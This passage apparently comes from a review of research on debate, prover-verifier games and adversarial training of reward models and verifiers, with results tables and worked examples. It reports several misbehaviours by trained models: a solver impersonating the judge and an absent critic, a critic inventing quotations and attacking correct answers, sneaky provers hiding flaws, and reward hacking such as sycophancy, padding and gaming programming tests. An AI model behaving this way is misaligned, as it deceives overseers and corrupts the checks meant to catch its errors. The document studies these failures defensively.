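| The judge, after Bob's critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| The answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key ((74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45), but the gain was only about two points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is the higher one, but warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent. The 45% also depends on a single run with the answer key.

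The larger difference appeared after the peak. With the judge alone, Alice's rewards kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. With Bob present, MCC held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. The 72.6% therefore overstates how well training with the judge alone works, because a developer would have to stop at the right moment to get that result and couldn't know when that was without an answer key.

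Some of this stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch taught Alice to solve problems. Alice therefore changed more slowly, which could have delayed hacking as well as learning. A run with the judge alone at the same low rate would help separate the effect of debate from that of slower training. The difference in what Alice learned is harder to explain by slower training.

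When trained with the judge alone, Alice was writing remarks in the voice of the judge or of Bob in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. Alice answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 would be the first one typed in the afternoon. The correct count is 704, because letter 9 could arrive at any point in the afternoon or could have been typed before lunch. Alice also wrote in its solution that "Bob can't find flaws" and that the judge found the logic clean, although no Bob took part in that run. The judge accepted the answer. During training, the judge's written assessments shrank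 from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a real Bob, Alice showed no such impersonation late in training. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand why debate keeps the judge reliable. For this exploit, a plausible reason is that Alice gains little by inventing a concession from Bob when the judge then reads what Bob actually wrote.

Some of Bob's critiques were what the designers wanted. When Alice found the minimum of an expression by assuming that a sum could reach a lower bound, Bob explained in fewer than 100 words that no permitted values reach it. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the solution. On another problem, Bob claimed that Alice's correct solution contained a contradiction, but the judge checked the claim and sided with Alice.

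Bob's standard prompt told it to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions. Bob often did so early in training but rarely did later, because the reward for rejections outweighed the instruction. A different prompt, which asked for the strongest evidence against Alice, eventually led to the same behaviour.

Theorists had worried that training would cycle, so Kenton and colleagues had each player face slightly earlier and slightly later versions of the other. Alice kept improving until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%. Neither made consistent progress after that, and the researchers saw no clear cycles. The versions were only 5% of the training run apart, so the test gives little evidence about whether a late Bob could still catch the tricks of a much earlier Alice.

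The experiments also tested two ways of helping the judge without an opponent, and both did worse than the plain judge. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. Making Alice write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems. Alice's ability to please the judge carried over to new problems better than its ability to solve them. This suggests that exploits are so easy to learn because a trick that works on the judge works on almost any question, whereas a piece of mathematics helps with a few. If that holds more widely, a small share of hackable problems in a training set could do damage far beyond those problems.

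### A weaker judge, and players told to cheat

Debate can help people supervise systems much more capable than themselves only if it keeps working as the judge gets relatively weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself. Hacking then began sooner than with the normal judge. A critique slowed it, and a critique followed by a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further. With the rebuttal, Alice's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy under the normal judge with a critique alone. In preliminary runs, a rebuttal had not helped the normal judge.

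By contrast, Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added almost nothing when the models were untrained. Their judges were less handicapped, and their critics had not been trained to bluff. In Google DeepMind's runs with the weak judge, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution or claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and a reply is more useful when the critique is false. But the rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations against Bob, and Kenton and colleagues call the result only a tentative point in favour of longer debates.

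They also tested a player that starts out trying to mislead, by prompting Alice to give a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Alice complied at first, sometimes mentioning the plan in its visible solution. During training it learned to ignore the prompt, and its accuracy rose to about the usual peak, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win votes than defending a wrong answer. Accuracy also recovered without Bob in the game, so the recovery isn't evidence for debate, although debate again kept the judge reliable for longer.

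Prompting a model to give wrong answers induces only a mild form of misalignment. The model gave them only because the prompt instructed it to, and nothing in its earlier training had rewarded doing so. Kenton and colleagues leave the study of models that have learned to deceive to later work.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

In the early runs without a word limit, Bob won on almost every problem because this judge tends to believe whoever writes more. According to a blog post by Kenton and colleagues, Alice's accuracy then collapsed.

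The word limit also offsets Bob's last-mover advantage. At 150 words, Bob already wrote more aggressively and sometimes dominated, though Alice's accuracy remained stable. All the successful debate runs had a limit, and Kenton and colleagues think that without one, training current models produces a critic that hacks the judge by default.

The word limit leaves Bob little room to explain a subtle error. It might also have to change with the subject, and it would be hard to choose without an answer key. Kenton and colleagues found that limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar results, which is some evidence that the exact number doesn't matter for these problems.

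A side experiment shows that lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain Bob's trouble. Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and rewarded Bob using the answer key. Bob learned to say whether a solution was right reasonably well, but improved slowly when it had to persuade the frozen judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or the judge too stubborn. In either case, telling the judge the truth was a slow way for Bob to increase its reward, even when the reward depended only on the truth. In ordinary debate training, Bob is rewarded only for rejections, so it has an obvious incentive to use emphatic language.

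The judge's task adds to the difficulty because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is right, not whether the argument is sound, and a flawed argument can still reach the right answer. When Bob finds a real gap, the judge may have to solve the problem itself to know whether the gap affects the answer, which is the work debate is supposed to spare it.

### A critic that taught the judge to reject correct answers

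Kenton and colleagues compare their result with a concurrent experiment in which the solver and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B and the problems came from MATH, a set of competition math problems. The solver's answers improved there too, and when the judge was weak, they improved more with a critic than without one. But the judge's verdicts got worse as the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer format, in which the solver could reply and the critic then spoke again, the critic learned to call the solution correct at first and attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer answer.

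Kenton and colleagues attribute much of the difference to *saturation*, meaning that the Qwen model could already solve most of MATH before training. They think this led the experimenters to cap its private reasoning at 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Saturation could also explain the critic's behaviour. If 95% of solutions are right and the judge is accurate, an honest critic can win at most 5% of the time, and nearly all the remaining reward comes from attacking correct solutions. On Google DeepMind's harder problems, a quarter or more of Alice's answers were wrong throughout, so Bob had more real errors to point out.

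The judges also differed. The weaker judge in the MATH experiment was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whereas Google DeepMind's judge could solve two thirds of the problems itself. But a stronger judge only partly explains the difference in results, because rejections of correct solutions still increased, though more gradually, when a copy of the Qwen model was the judge.

The length of the critiques may matter most. The MATH critic could write several hundred words, and it dominated the game. Google DeepMind's critic also dominated when it could write at length, and the judge stayed reliable only in runs that limited the critic's length. The solver, however, kept improving in the MATH experiment but collapsed in Google DeepMind's early runs.

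The hypothetical judges above show how answers can improve while the judge deteriorates. The judge hacked by the critic accepts 20% of right answers and about 3% of wrong ones. It is a very poor judge, but right answers still receive six times as much reward as wrong ones. The judge hacked by the solver has almost the same MCC, but it accepts 99% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, so right answers receive only slightly more reward. This fits the inequality from the theory of adding an opponent. If the MATH critic had kept improving until the judge rejected every answer, its solver would presumably have stopped learning as well.

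### Does it matter if the critic lies?

The designers would accept a lying Bob if it made Alice more careful. Kenton and colleagues' blog post compares Bob to a lawyer who argues the case as forcefully as possible whatever the truth. The experiments give some support to the idea that such a Bob can still help Alice improve. The MATH solver improved against a critic that condemned everything. With Google DeepMind's weakened judge, a Bob instructed to mislead invented arithmetic errors throughout training and often fooled the judge, yet Alice's accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary Bob.

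Kenton and colleagues are uneasy about Bob's tactics all the same, and there are reasons for concern besides the cost of the word limit.

Alice and Bob share the same weights, so each time training rewards Bob for a fabricated quotation, it also changes the model that will later answer users as Alice. Different prompts may keep the two behaviors separate, and Alice's solutions did become more honest as Bob's critiques became less honest. But the blog post's case for debate depends on the worry that small rewarded acts of cheating can generalize into a broad willingness to cheat. If that happens to a coding agent that tampers with its tests, it could also happen to a model that spends half of its training bluffing. Giving Bob separate weights would remove most of this risk but double the memory needed. The published measurements cover mathematical accuracy and the judge's reliability, and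 neither would reveal such a change.

A dishonest critic is also of little use after training. Kenton and colleagues suggest that developers could sometimes run the whole debate on a deployed model's answers to catch bad behaviour, but this would raise too many false alarms if the critic persuaded the judge to reject most correct answers.

Google DeepMind's judge could dismiss the false objection about logarithms because it could redo the algebra, but it can't check in the same way whether a literature review is fair. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive and flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones on such non-mathematical tasks. They propose measuring this by using a more powerful model in place of the answer key.

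In a subject with no answer key, a developer can't directly observe whether good answers still survive the critic much more often than bad ones. Bob's lies are then one of the few visible signs that this gap may be shrinking. The safest course would be to mix in problems with known answers and keep checking how often right and wrong solutions pass.

### Does the critic have to learn?

In preliminary experiments at DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues used frozen models as the critic, Bob, and Alice did no better than with the judge alone, and sometimes worse. They conclude that Bob has to train alongside Alice. They give no figures for these runs, so it is hard to tell how good the frozen critics were or what word limit they had.

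Researchers at Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate as a training method, came to a different result in 2026 by searching instead of training. Their method is *best-of-N* sampling, in which a model produces several outputs and the experimenter keeps the one that scores highest. It can imitate the direction in which reinforcement learning would push a model at much lower cost, and lets the experimenter optimize the solver and the critic by different amounts. For each question:

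1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions, and 50 critiques of each.
2. A weaker model, the judge, reads each solution with each critique and gives a probability that the solution is right.
3. The method works out how each solution would score against a critic that picks the most damaging of m critiques.
4. It then works out which solution the solver would submit if it picked the best-scoring of n, and how often that solution is right.

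Nobody has to draw new samples for each n and m. If a solution ranks k-th from the bottom among N, the chance that it is the best of n random draws is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks higher, and the second removes the cases where every draw ranks lower. With N = 50 and n = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance of being selected, and the top ten together have an 89% chance.

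The team tried this on 28 questions from three sources: programming problems, the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. On the programming problems, optimizing the solver against the judge alone raised its win rate and lowered its accuracy, a small example of reward hacking. Adding an unoptimized critic corrected this and also helped with the proofs. Letting the critic choose the best of ten critiques instead of a random one made no measurable difference on any of the three.

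Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programs and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Extra thinking didn't explain the gains on programs and puzzles, but on the proofs, giving the solver as much extra thinking as the debate had used worked better than debate.

The results varied somewhat between questions. In five of the ten programming problems, stronger critiques helped because they contained an input on which the program fails. One program used a made-up formula for the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. In a weak critique, the critic tried a small case, got 6, the same as the formula, and concluded that the match was accidental. The judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right. In a stronger critique, the critic used the same case but said that the true answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.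 The true answer is 5, because the walker starts in the middle of three points in a row, takes one step to reach an end, and needs four more on average to reach the other end. The judge, which had to answer in a single word, didn't catch the critic's arithmetic mistake, but the mistake was harmless here because the program's answer of 6 is wrong either way.

The two findings about frozen critics conflict less than they appear to. Arcadia Alignment's method scores each solution by its average result against all 50 critiques, which gave even its unoptimized critic an advantage that a critic in training lacks. A follow-up analysis in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's post found that averaging over extra critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging one hardly helped, except on programs when there was also a rebuttal. Google DeepMind's Alice faced only one critique at a time. Eight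 votes reduce the variation in the judge's verdicts, but they can't compensate for a critique that misses the point.

The strength of optimization differs far more. Picking the best of ten samples makes any particular output at most ten times as likely. If a model impersonates the judge in one solution out of 10,000, a best-of-ten search raises that to at most one in 1,000. Reinforcement learning raised it to almost every solution. The search also treats each question separately, so it can't learn a trick from one question and apply it to the rest, which is how the worst exploits spread in Google DeepMind's runs. A frozen critic that is adequate against a best-of-ten search may therefore be useless against a solver that has spent thousands of training steps learning what the critic misses.

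| | Google DeepMind | MATH experiment | Best-of-N search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen3-30B | Mainly Qwen3.6-35B, answering in one word |
| Room to improve | A third of problems unsolved at the start | Little, before the cap on reasoning | Questions the solver got right at most 60% of the time |
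| Optimization | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Best of 10 or 20 samples |
| Length of critique | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs |
| Effect of adding a critic | Higher accuracy, reliable judge | Higher accuracy with the weaker judge, which became less reliable | Higher accuracy on most tasks |
| Learning critic against fixed critic | Learning critic better, in preliminary runs | No comparison | No measurable difference |

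Arcadia Alignment's team considers its result inconclusive. The more the search optimizes the critic, the fewer critiques the estimate depends on, so noise grows along with any benefit. The debaters also had no private reasoning. Critics often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, and by then a judge had good reason to distrust them. The team suspects that a critic that learns may matter only once the solver has learned to beat a fixed critic, and its search did not reach that point.

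Google DeepMind's finding is therefore the more relevant of the two for a long training run, although the evidence for it is thin. The search results suggest showing each solution to several critics and averaging the verdicts, which would take fewer resources but which neither team has tested in training.

### Training on the prover–estimator protocol

All of these experiments used free-form critiques. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, instead tried to train models on prover–estimator debate, in which the prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims and the estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each. They used the same kind of reading questions as Arnesen and his co-authors, but both players could read the story. The players began as separate copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. A much stronger model, which stayed fixed, decided whether the final claims were true.

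Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, and in a sample debate from a three-billion-parameter model its probabilities stayed close to one half. The prover's rewards were mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed during training. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Larger models, with three and eight billion parameters, did no better.

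Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't reliably produce an equilibrium that training can find, and that this failure is structural and not just a matter of scale. The first conclusion is a fair warning, since the theorem about the protocol assumes that the players find good strategies and doesn't explain how. The second goes further than the evidence. The prover was updated only every fifth iteration, or about 20 times in a run of 100, which is probably too few to learn much. A model that can't split a claim into relevant parts hasn't yet learned to play the game, so its failure doesn't show that training leads to a bad equilibrium.

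The set-up also departed from the protocol. The estimator was trained to match the strong model's verdicts on individual subclaims, not to beat the prover. Those verdicts were noisy, and they would not exist in the cases debate is meant for. Guan and Hou list several of these limits and propose a more gradual approach, which starts with claims that a program can check, trains the estimator until its probabilities are accurate, and only then lets the two players adapt to each other. Their debates were also too shallow to hide a flaw in a long chain of subclaims, so the experiment did not test the problem that the protocol was designed to solve.

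## Experiments that train the judge against an adversary

In the debate experiments the judge stayed frozen, so any exploit that the critic missed kept working. Developers can also use exploits to repair the judge by collecting answers that fooled it, marking them as wrong and training it again. Labeling these answers correctly is hard because the judge accepted them, so retraining it on its own verdicts would only teach it to accept them again. Correct labels must come from another source, and each method below uses a different one.

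### A verifier with an answer key

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* uses the most reliable source, an answer key. In this 2024 experiment, a team at OpenAI trained models of the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems. A small model was the verifier. A much larger one was the prover, and its prompt told it to be either *helpful*, solving the problem correctly, or *sneaky*, hiding a flaw that changes the answer. Training went in rounds:

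1. A fresh copy of the verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones. The solutions come from the untrained prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong.
2. A fresh copy of the prover trains by reinforcement learning against this verifier, which is now frozen. It plays each role half the time.
3. The prover's new solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round.

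The reward rule that worked best prioritizes convincing the verifier. A solution that scores below the average of its batch earns −1, whatever its answer. A solution that beats the average earns the margin it won by if its answer suits the prover's role, and loses that amount otherwise. With a margin of 0.8, the sneaky prover earns 0.8 for a wrong solution and loses 0.8 for a right one.

The theorem behind the game instead assumes that any solution suited to the role earns more than any solution that isn't. When the team tried a rule of that kind, the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. The team suspects that the two roles had drifted into different styles, because a very small classifier could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones throughout training. The labels were all correct, but a verifier could predict them from style and learn little about mathematics. Under the better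 rule, the classifier was almost perfect by the end of the first round but no better than guessing in the last.

As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a convincing wrong solution, and the errors in its solutions became smaller. One early solution that the verifier scored highly, to a problem about unsold lemonade, digresses into speculation about the seller's relatives. A late one works out how two flatmates should split the cost of paint. Every step is sensible except that it gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75.

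The results depended on the relative size of the verifier and the prover. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. The team couldn't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause in either case. If similarity between the models was the cause, that is a problem for anyone who wants to use copies of one model in every role, as debate researchers often do.

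The work aimed to help people check answers. The team gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution and collected 15,983 judgements. When the prover was trained only for correct answers, it wrote longer solutions, solved each problem several times over and eventually became unintelligible, and the contractors got slower and less accurate at checking its work. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to check with each round. By the end, people could check them about as well as the untrained prover's, although the trained prover solved many more problems.

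People also seemed to find sneaky solutions harder to catch in later rounds. This evidence is weak. It comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

### Why the verifier commits first

In each round, the verifier commits to its rule before the prover looks for ways around it. This order ruled out useless equilibria in Anil and colleagues' game, and the OpenAI team's theorem also relies on it. At equilibrium, the verifier would reject every wrong solution, including those nobody has sent, because the sneaky prover would gain by sending any that passed.

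The theorem assumes that the prover can produce any solution and that some verifier could judge every solution correctly. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) examines what happens to such results under weaker assumptions, using the original game by Anil and colleagues, in which the prover sends a single message. Equilibria in that game match working methods of proof if the prover always sends the same message for the same problem and the verifier picks at random among fixed rules. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that without those restrictions, a verifier-first equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a working method of proof.

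An invented case shows how the two can come apart. Suppose half of all claims are true and a limited verifier has two rules to choose from:

- Rule A accepts every true claim and rejects each false one with a probability of 70%.
- Rule B is right about 99% of claims, but the rest are false claims that always get through.

Rule A is right 85% of the time on average and Rule B 99%, so a verifier rewarded for average accuracy picks Rule B. But only Rule A is a working proof system, because running it ten times and accepting only claims that pass every time would let a false claim through about six times in a million. Repetition doesn't make Rule B more accurate, and a prover that can choose its claims will choose false ones that always pass. Hammond and Adam-Day distinguish a verifier's average error from its worst-case error, and argue that safety-critical uses should be judged by worst-case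 error.

They also point out that a verifier that receives a single message can only check problems in NP, while one that questions the prover over many rounds can check problems in PSPACE, as in debate. A verifier that questions two provers separately can check even harder problems.

With all of these changes, the verifier still needs labels. In a classical interactive proof, a mathematician writes the verifier's rule and proves that it works. Hammond and Adam-Day's verifier has to learn its rule, so they assume a set of examples labeled with the correct answers.

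### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was easier to check than a prover trained only for correct answers, but it solved fewer problems. This loss of accuracy is called the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, a February 2026 paper by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, reports that OpenAI's prover reached about 60% on the grade-school problems, compared with 80% for training on correctness alone.

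The OpenAI team thought its comparison might overstate the tax. The prover had to reason in the same text that the verifier read, so simplifying the text may have made the reasoning worse. The team suggested training one model to solve problems and another to explain the solutions.

Kim and Lee trained a verifier against an adversary. They first trained a *solver* only to get correct answers, then kept it fixed. A *translator* rewrites each of the solver's solutions in a form the verifier can check, without changing the final answer. A *sneaky translator* receives the correct answer and writes a convincing argument for a different one. The verifier trains with the answer key to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

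| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One prover that solves and explains, as in OpenAI's game | 22.3% |

The design nearly guarantees that the loss of accuracy disappears, because a translator that copies the solver's answer has the solver's accuracy, and this one copied it 99.8% of the time. The study still needed to test whether the translations are as easy to check as solutions from the original game, but Kim and Lee ran no tests with people. They report that translations became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to succeed in the second round than in the first.

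The 22.3% is also a poor measure of the tax. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their version of the original game did not let the prover reason before writing its proof, which may have been a main cause of its low score.

Splitting the roles also creates a new difficulty, because the translator has to argue for the solver's answer even on the 43% of problems the solver gets wrong. Kim and Lee therefore reward the translator for convincing the verifier when the solver is right, and reduce its reward if it convinces the verifier more than average when the solver is wrong. The rewards of the solver, the verifier and both translators all depend on the answer key, so the new game relies on labels even more than the old one.

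### Labels from disagreement between reward models

Most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer to check responses against, so developers train a *reward model* on pairs of responses where people marked the one they preferred, and then train the chatbot to score well with it. Asking people to label every new exploit would be slow and expensive. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human labelers with a second reward model.

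Their attacker is a language model that learns to write responses which the target reward model likes and the other one hates. If R₁ is the target's score and R₂ the other model's, the attacker earns

R₁ − λR₂

as long as R₁ is above the target's average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. If it isn't, the attacker earns less than any successful attack would. The weight λ was around 10. With λ = 10, a response scoring 1 with the target and −2 with the other model earns 21, while one that scores 1 with both earns −9.

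The team kept only attacks on which the two models disagreed far more than they do on ordinary responses. It added each attack to the training data as the rejected response in a pair, with an ordinary, above-average response as the preferred one. About 1,000 pairs were enough, and adding more made the results worse, probably because the attacks were too similar to one another. After two rounds, the attacker could no longer find an attack that worked.

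Disagreement is a usable label only in extreme cases. In a simulation where a third model stood in for human preferences, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 among the attacker's responses but only −0.05 among ordinary ones, so penalizing all disagreement would mostly add noise.

People then compared the attacks with ordinary responses, without knowing which were which. They judged the attacks worse in 100% of cases for one leading reward model, 83% for a second and 79% for a third, which had 340 billion parameters. One model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to responses without punctuation. If the pairs used for training were of similar quality, up to a fifth of the automatic labels may have been wrong or doubtful.

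A chatbot could train against a repaired reward model for two to three times as many steps before its quality began to fall. Its best quality was only slightly higher, so the main gain was more leeway in when to stop training. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training.

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses bad responses that both reward models score highly. The attacker gets no reward for finding these responses, so they never enter the training data.

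### A hacker and an auditor

Reward models trained on the same human preferences are likely to share mistakes. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) left the reward model unchanged and trained a separate network to detect responses that exploited it.

This network, the *Auditor*, reads the reward model's internal activations, the numbers from which it computes the score, and estimates the probability A that a response is genuinely good. A language model called the *Hacker* earns the reward model's score plus a multiple of log A. Since log A is zero when A = 1 and falls steeply as A approaches zero, the Hacker does best with responses that score highly without arousing suspicion. Once both have trained, the Auditor is frozen and a new model learns from the adjusted reward

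R · A^γ

where γ sets how harshly suspicion counts. On a test set in which every response had a high score, the reward model gave genuine responses 0.91 on average and exploits 0.89. The Auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, a response with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%.

The team trained the Auditor on examples of good responses and exploits. The good responses were ones that people had preferred, which the team also checked against a measure of real performance on the task. To label exploits, the team used the reward model's representation of each response as a point. The direction from a rejected response to the preferred one is roughly the direction of improvement, so the team labeled a Hacker response an exploit if it scored higher than the preferred response but lay in a different direction. An Auditor trained this way did about as well as one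 trained on exploits that the team had verified by measuring performance.

The team tested three kinds of reward hacking: sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), padding responses to make them longer, and gaming the tests for a program instead of solving the problem. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Training | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Gaming of tests |
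|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Reward model repaired by the method of Bukharin and colleagues | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Reward adjusted by the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

With the Auditor, the model kept nearly all of the gain in helpfulness and passed slightly more held-out programming tests than with the ordinary reward model. But it still gamed the tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

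The fourth and fifth rows use the same exploits, so the difference between them comes from how the developer uses those exploits. Beigi and colleagues say this is because a retrained reward model is a one-time repair, while the Auditor keeps working throughout training. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Auditor is frozen by then too. It seems more likely that the Auditor does better because it has access to information that the reward model loses when it reduces a response to a single score.

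The Auditor's standard of quality still comes from human preferences. Beigi and colleagues say it may miss failures that match what people preferred, and failures caused by faults in the preference data. If people preferred confident answers to accurate ones, the Auditor would treat confidence as genuine quality.

### Proofs, and a check on the checker

The largest project of this kind deals with mathematical proofs, which an answer key can't grade because a proof can reach the right conclusion by bad reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first collected 17,503 competition problems and had a language model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The researchers trained a verifier to write a critique of a proof and give it a score s′, with a reward of 1 − |s′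 − s|, where s was the mathematicians' score.

This reward has a loophole. A verifier that gives a bad proof a score of 0 earns full reward even if it invented the flaw it describes. To close the loophole, the team had experts grade the critiques and used those grades to train a *meta-verifier*, which judges whether the flaws in a critique exist and justify the score. The team then multiplied the original reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented flaw could reduce the reward to zero. The average quality of critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Both quality figures came from the same meta-verifier used in the reward, so they probably overstate the improvement somewhat.

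Google DeepMind's critic, Bob, exploited the same loophole by inventing quotations. A meta-verifier is one possible remedy, but it needs people who can grade critiques.

A *generator* then learned to write proofs that the verifier scores highly. At first it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws in them. The team therefore had it assess each proof and rewarded it with

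0.76 × (the verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment)

The generator receives a reward of 0 for a worthless proof that it rates as perfect, 0.24 for a worthless proof whose flaws it describes accurately, and 1 for a sound proof that it assesses accurately. It therefore has an incentive to report flaws rather than hide them, and a stronger incentive to fix them.

The generator is an adversary only in the sense that any system trained with reinforcement learning is one, because training reinforces whatever passes the check. No model in this design is rewarded specifically for deceiving the verifier. As the generator improved, its proofs became harder to judge, and the team used those proofs to retrain the verifier.

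Experts could not label proofs fast enough, so the team automated the labelling. The verifier writes many independent critiques of a proof. Several meta-verifications check each critique that reports a flaw, and a vote among their results decides whether the critique is upheld. If enough of the critiques that give the lowest score are upheld, the proof gets that score. If no critique finds a real flaw, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are dropped. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely, and the team says its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

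The best evidence that the verifier works comes from mathematicians who graded the system's proofs of competition problems. For each problem, the generator wrote 64 proofs and revised the most promising ones until one passed 64 separate checks or 16 rounds had gone by. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and for the others the generator had usually identified the real gaps itself. These results are good evidence only about proofs from a system trained to write correct proofs. Unlike OpenAI, the team did not test its verifier against a prover trained to write wrong proofs that pass.

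### Attacks the judge did not train against

A judge may learn to stop one adversary but remain vulnerable to others. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* tested for this by training new sneaky provers, which shared no weights with the helpful prover, under three reward rules. After the first round of training, none of the attacks found an exploit within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Verifiers ten times smaller remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fifth round.

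The team also tried a simpler loop without roles. They rewarded the prover only with the verifier's score, trained it until fewer than 20% of its answers were right, and then trained the next verifier on its solutions. These verifiers took longer to break in the same way, but they were only sometimes more robust when the team attacked them with sneaky provers.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports the most systematic test. It covers both reward models and the models that search engines use to rank passages, since both give a text a score. Nobody has to rate the texts for training, because scrambling some letters or inserting an unrelated sentence should never raise a text's score. Training penalizes the model whenever a damaged copy scores higher than the original.

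For reward models, the table shows how often each attack succeeded. The edits and swaps succeeded if they raised a rejected response's score above the preferred response's, while the inserted sentence only had to raise a response's score.

| Trained against | Crude edits to letters and words | Swaps guided by the model's gradients | Swaps for plausible words | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
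| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Crude edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| A combination of methods | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Robustness to one attack carries over only partly to others. Training on gradient-guided swaps helps a good deal against crude edits but hardly at all against inserted sentences. No version was trained on swaps for plausible words, so that column is the fairest test of how the models handle a new attack. The attack still succeeded 97% of the time against the combined model, though it needed 83 edits on average instead of 49. The high success rates partly reflect a generous budget of up to 512 steps, and a weaker attacker would succeed less often.

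Training search-ranking models against one attack sometimes made another more effective. In one type of model, training against crude edits raised the success rate of attacks that insert sentences from 21.1% to 23.0%.

Tamber and colleagues trained chatbots with the reward models and used a language model to judge them. The judge preferred the chatbot trained with a more robust reward model in about 46% of comparisons and the other chatbot in 39 to 43%, with the rest tied. The gain is small but statistically significant. This result is more relevant than the table because training pushes a chatbot toward whatever raises its score, not toward random letter swaps.

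Beigi and colleagues found that both attack and defence carry over from one kind of reward hacking to another, but unevenly. Training a Hacker only to game programming tests also raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. Detection carried over well between sycophancy and padding. An Auditor trained on one ranked a genuine response above an exploit of the other kind 75 to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was only 55 to 62% between programming and either of the other two.

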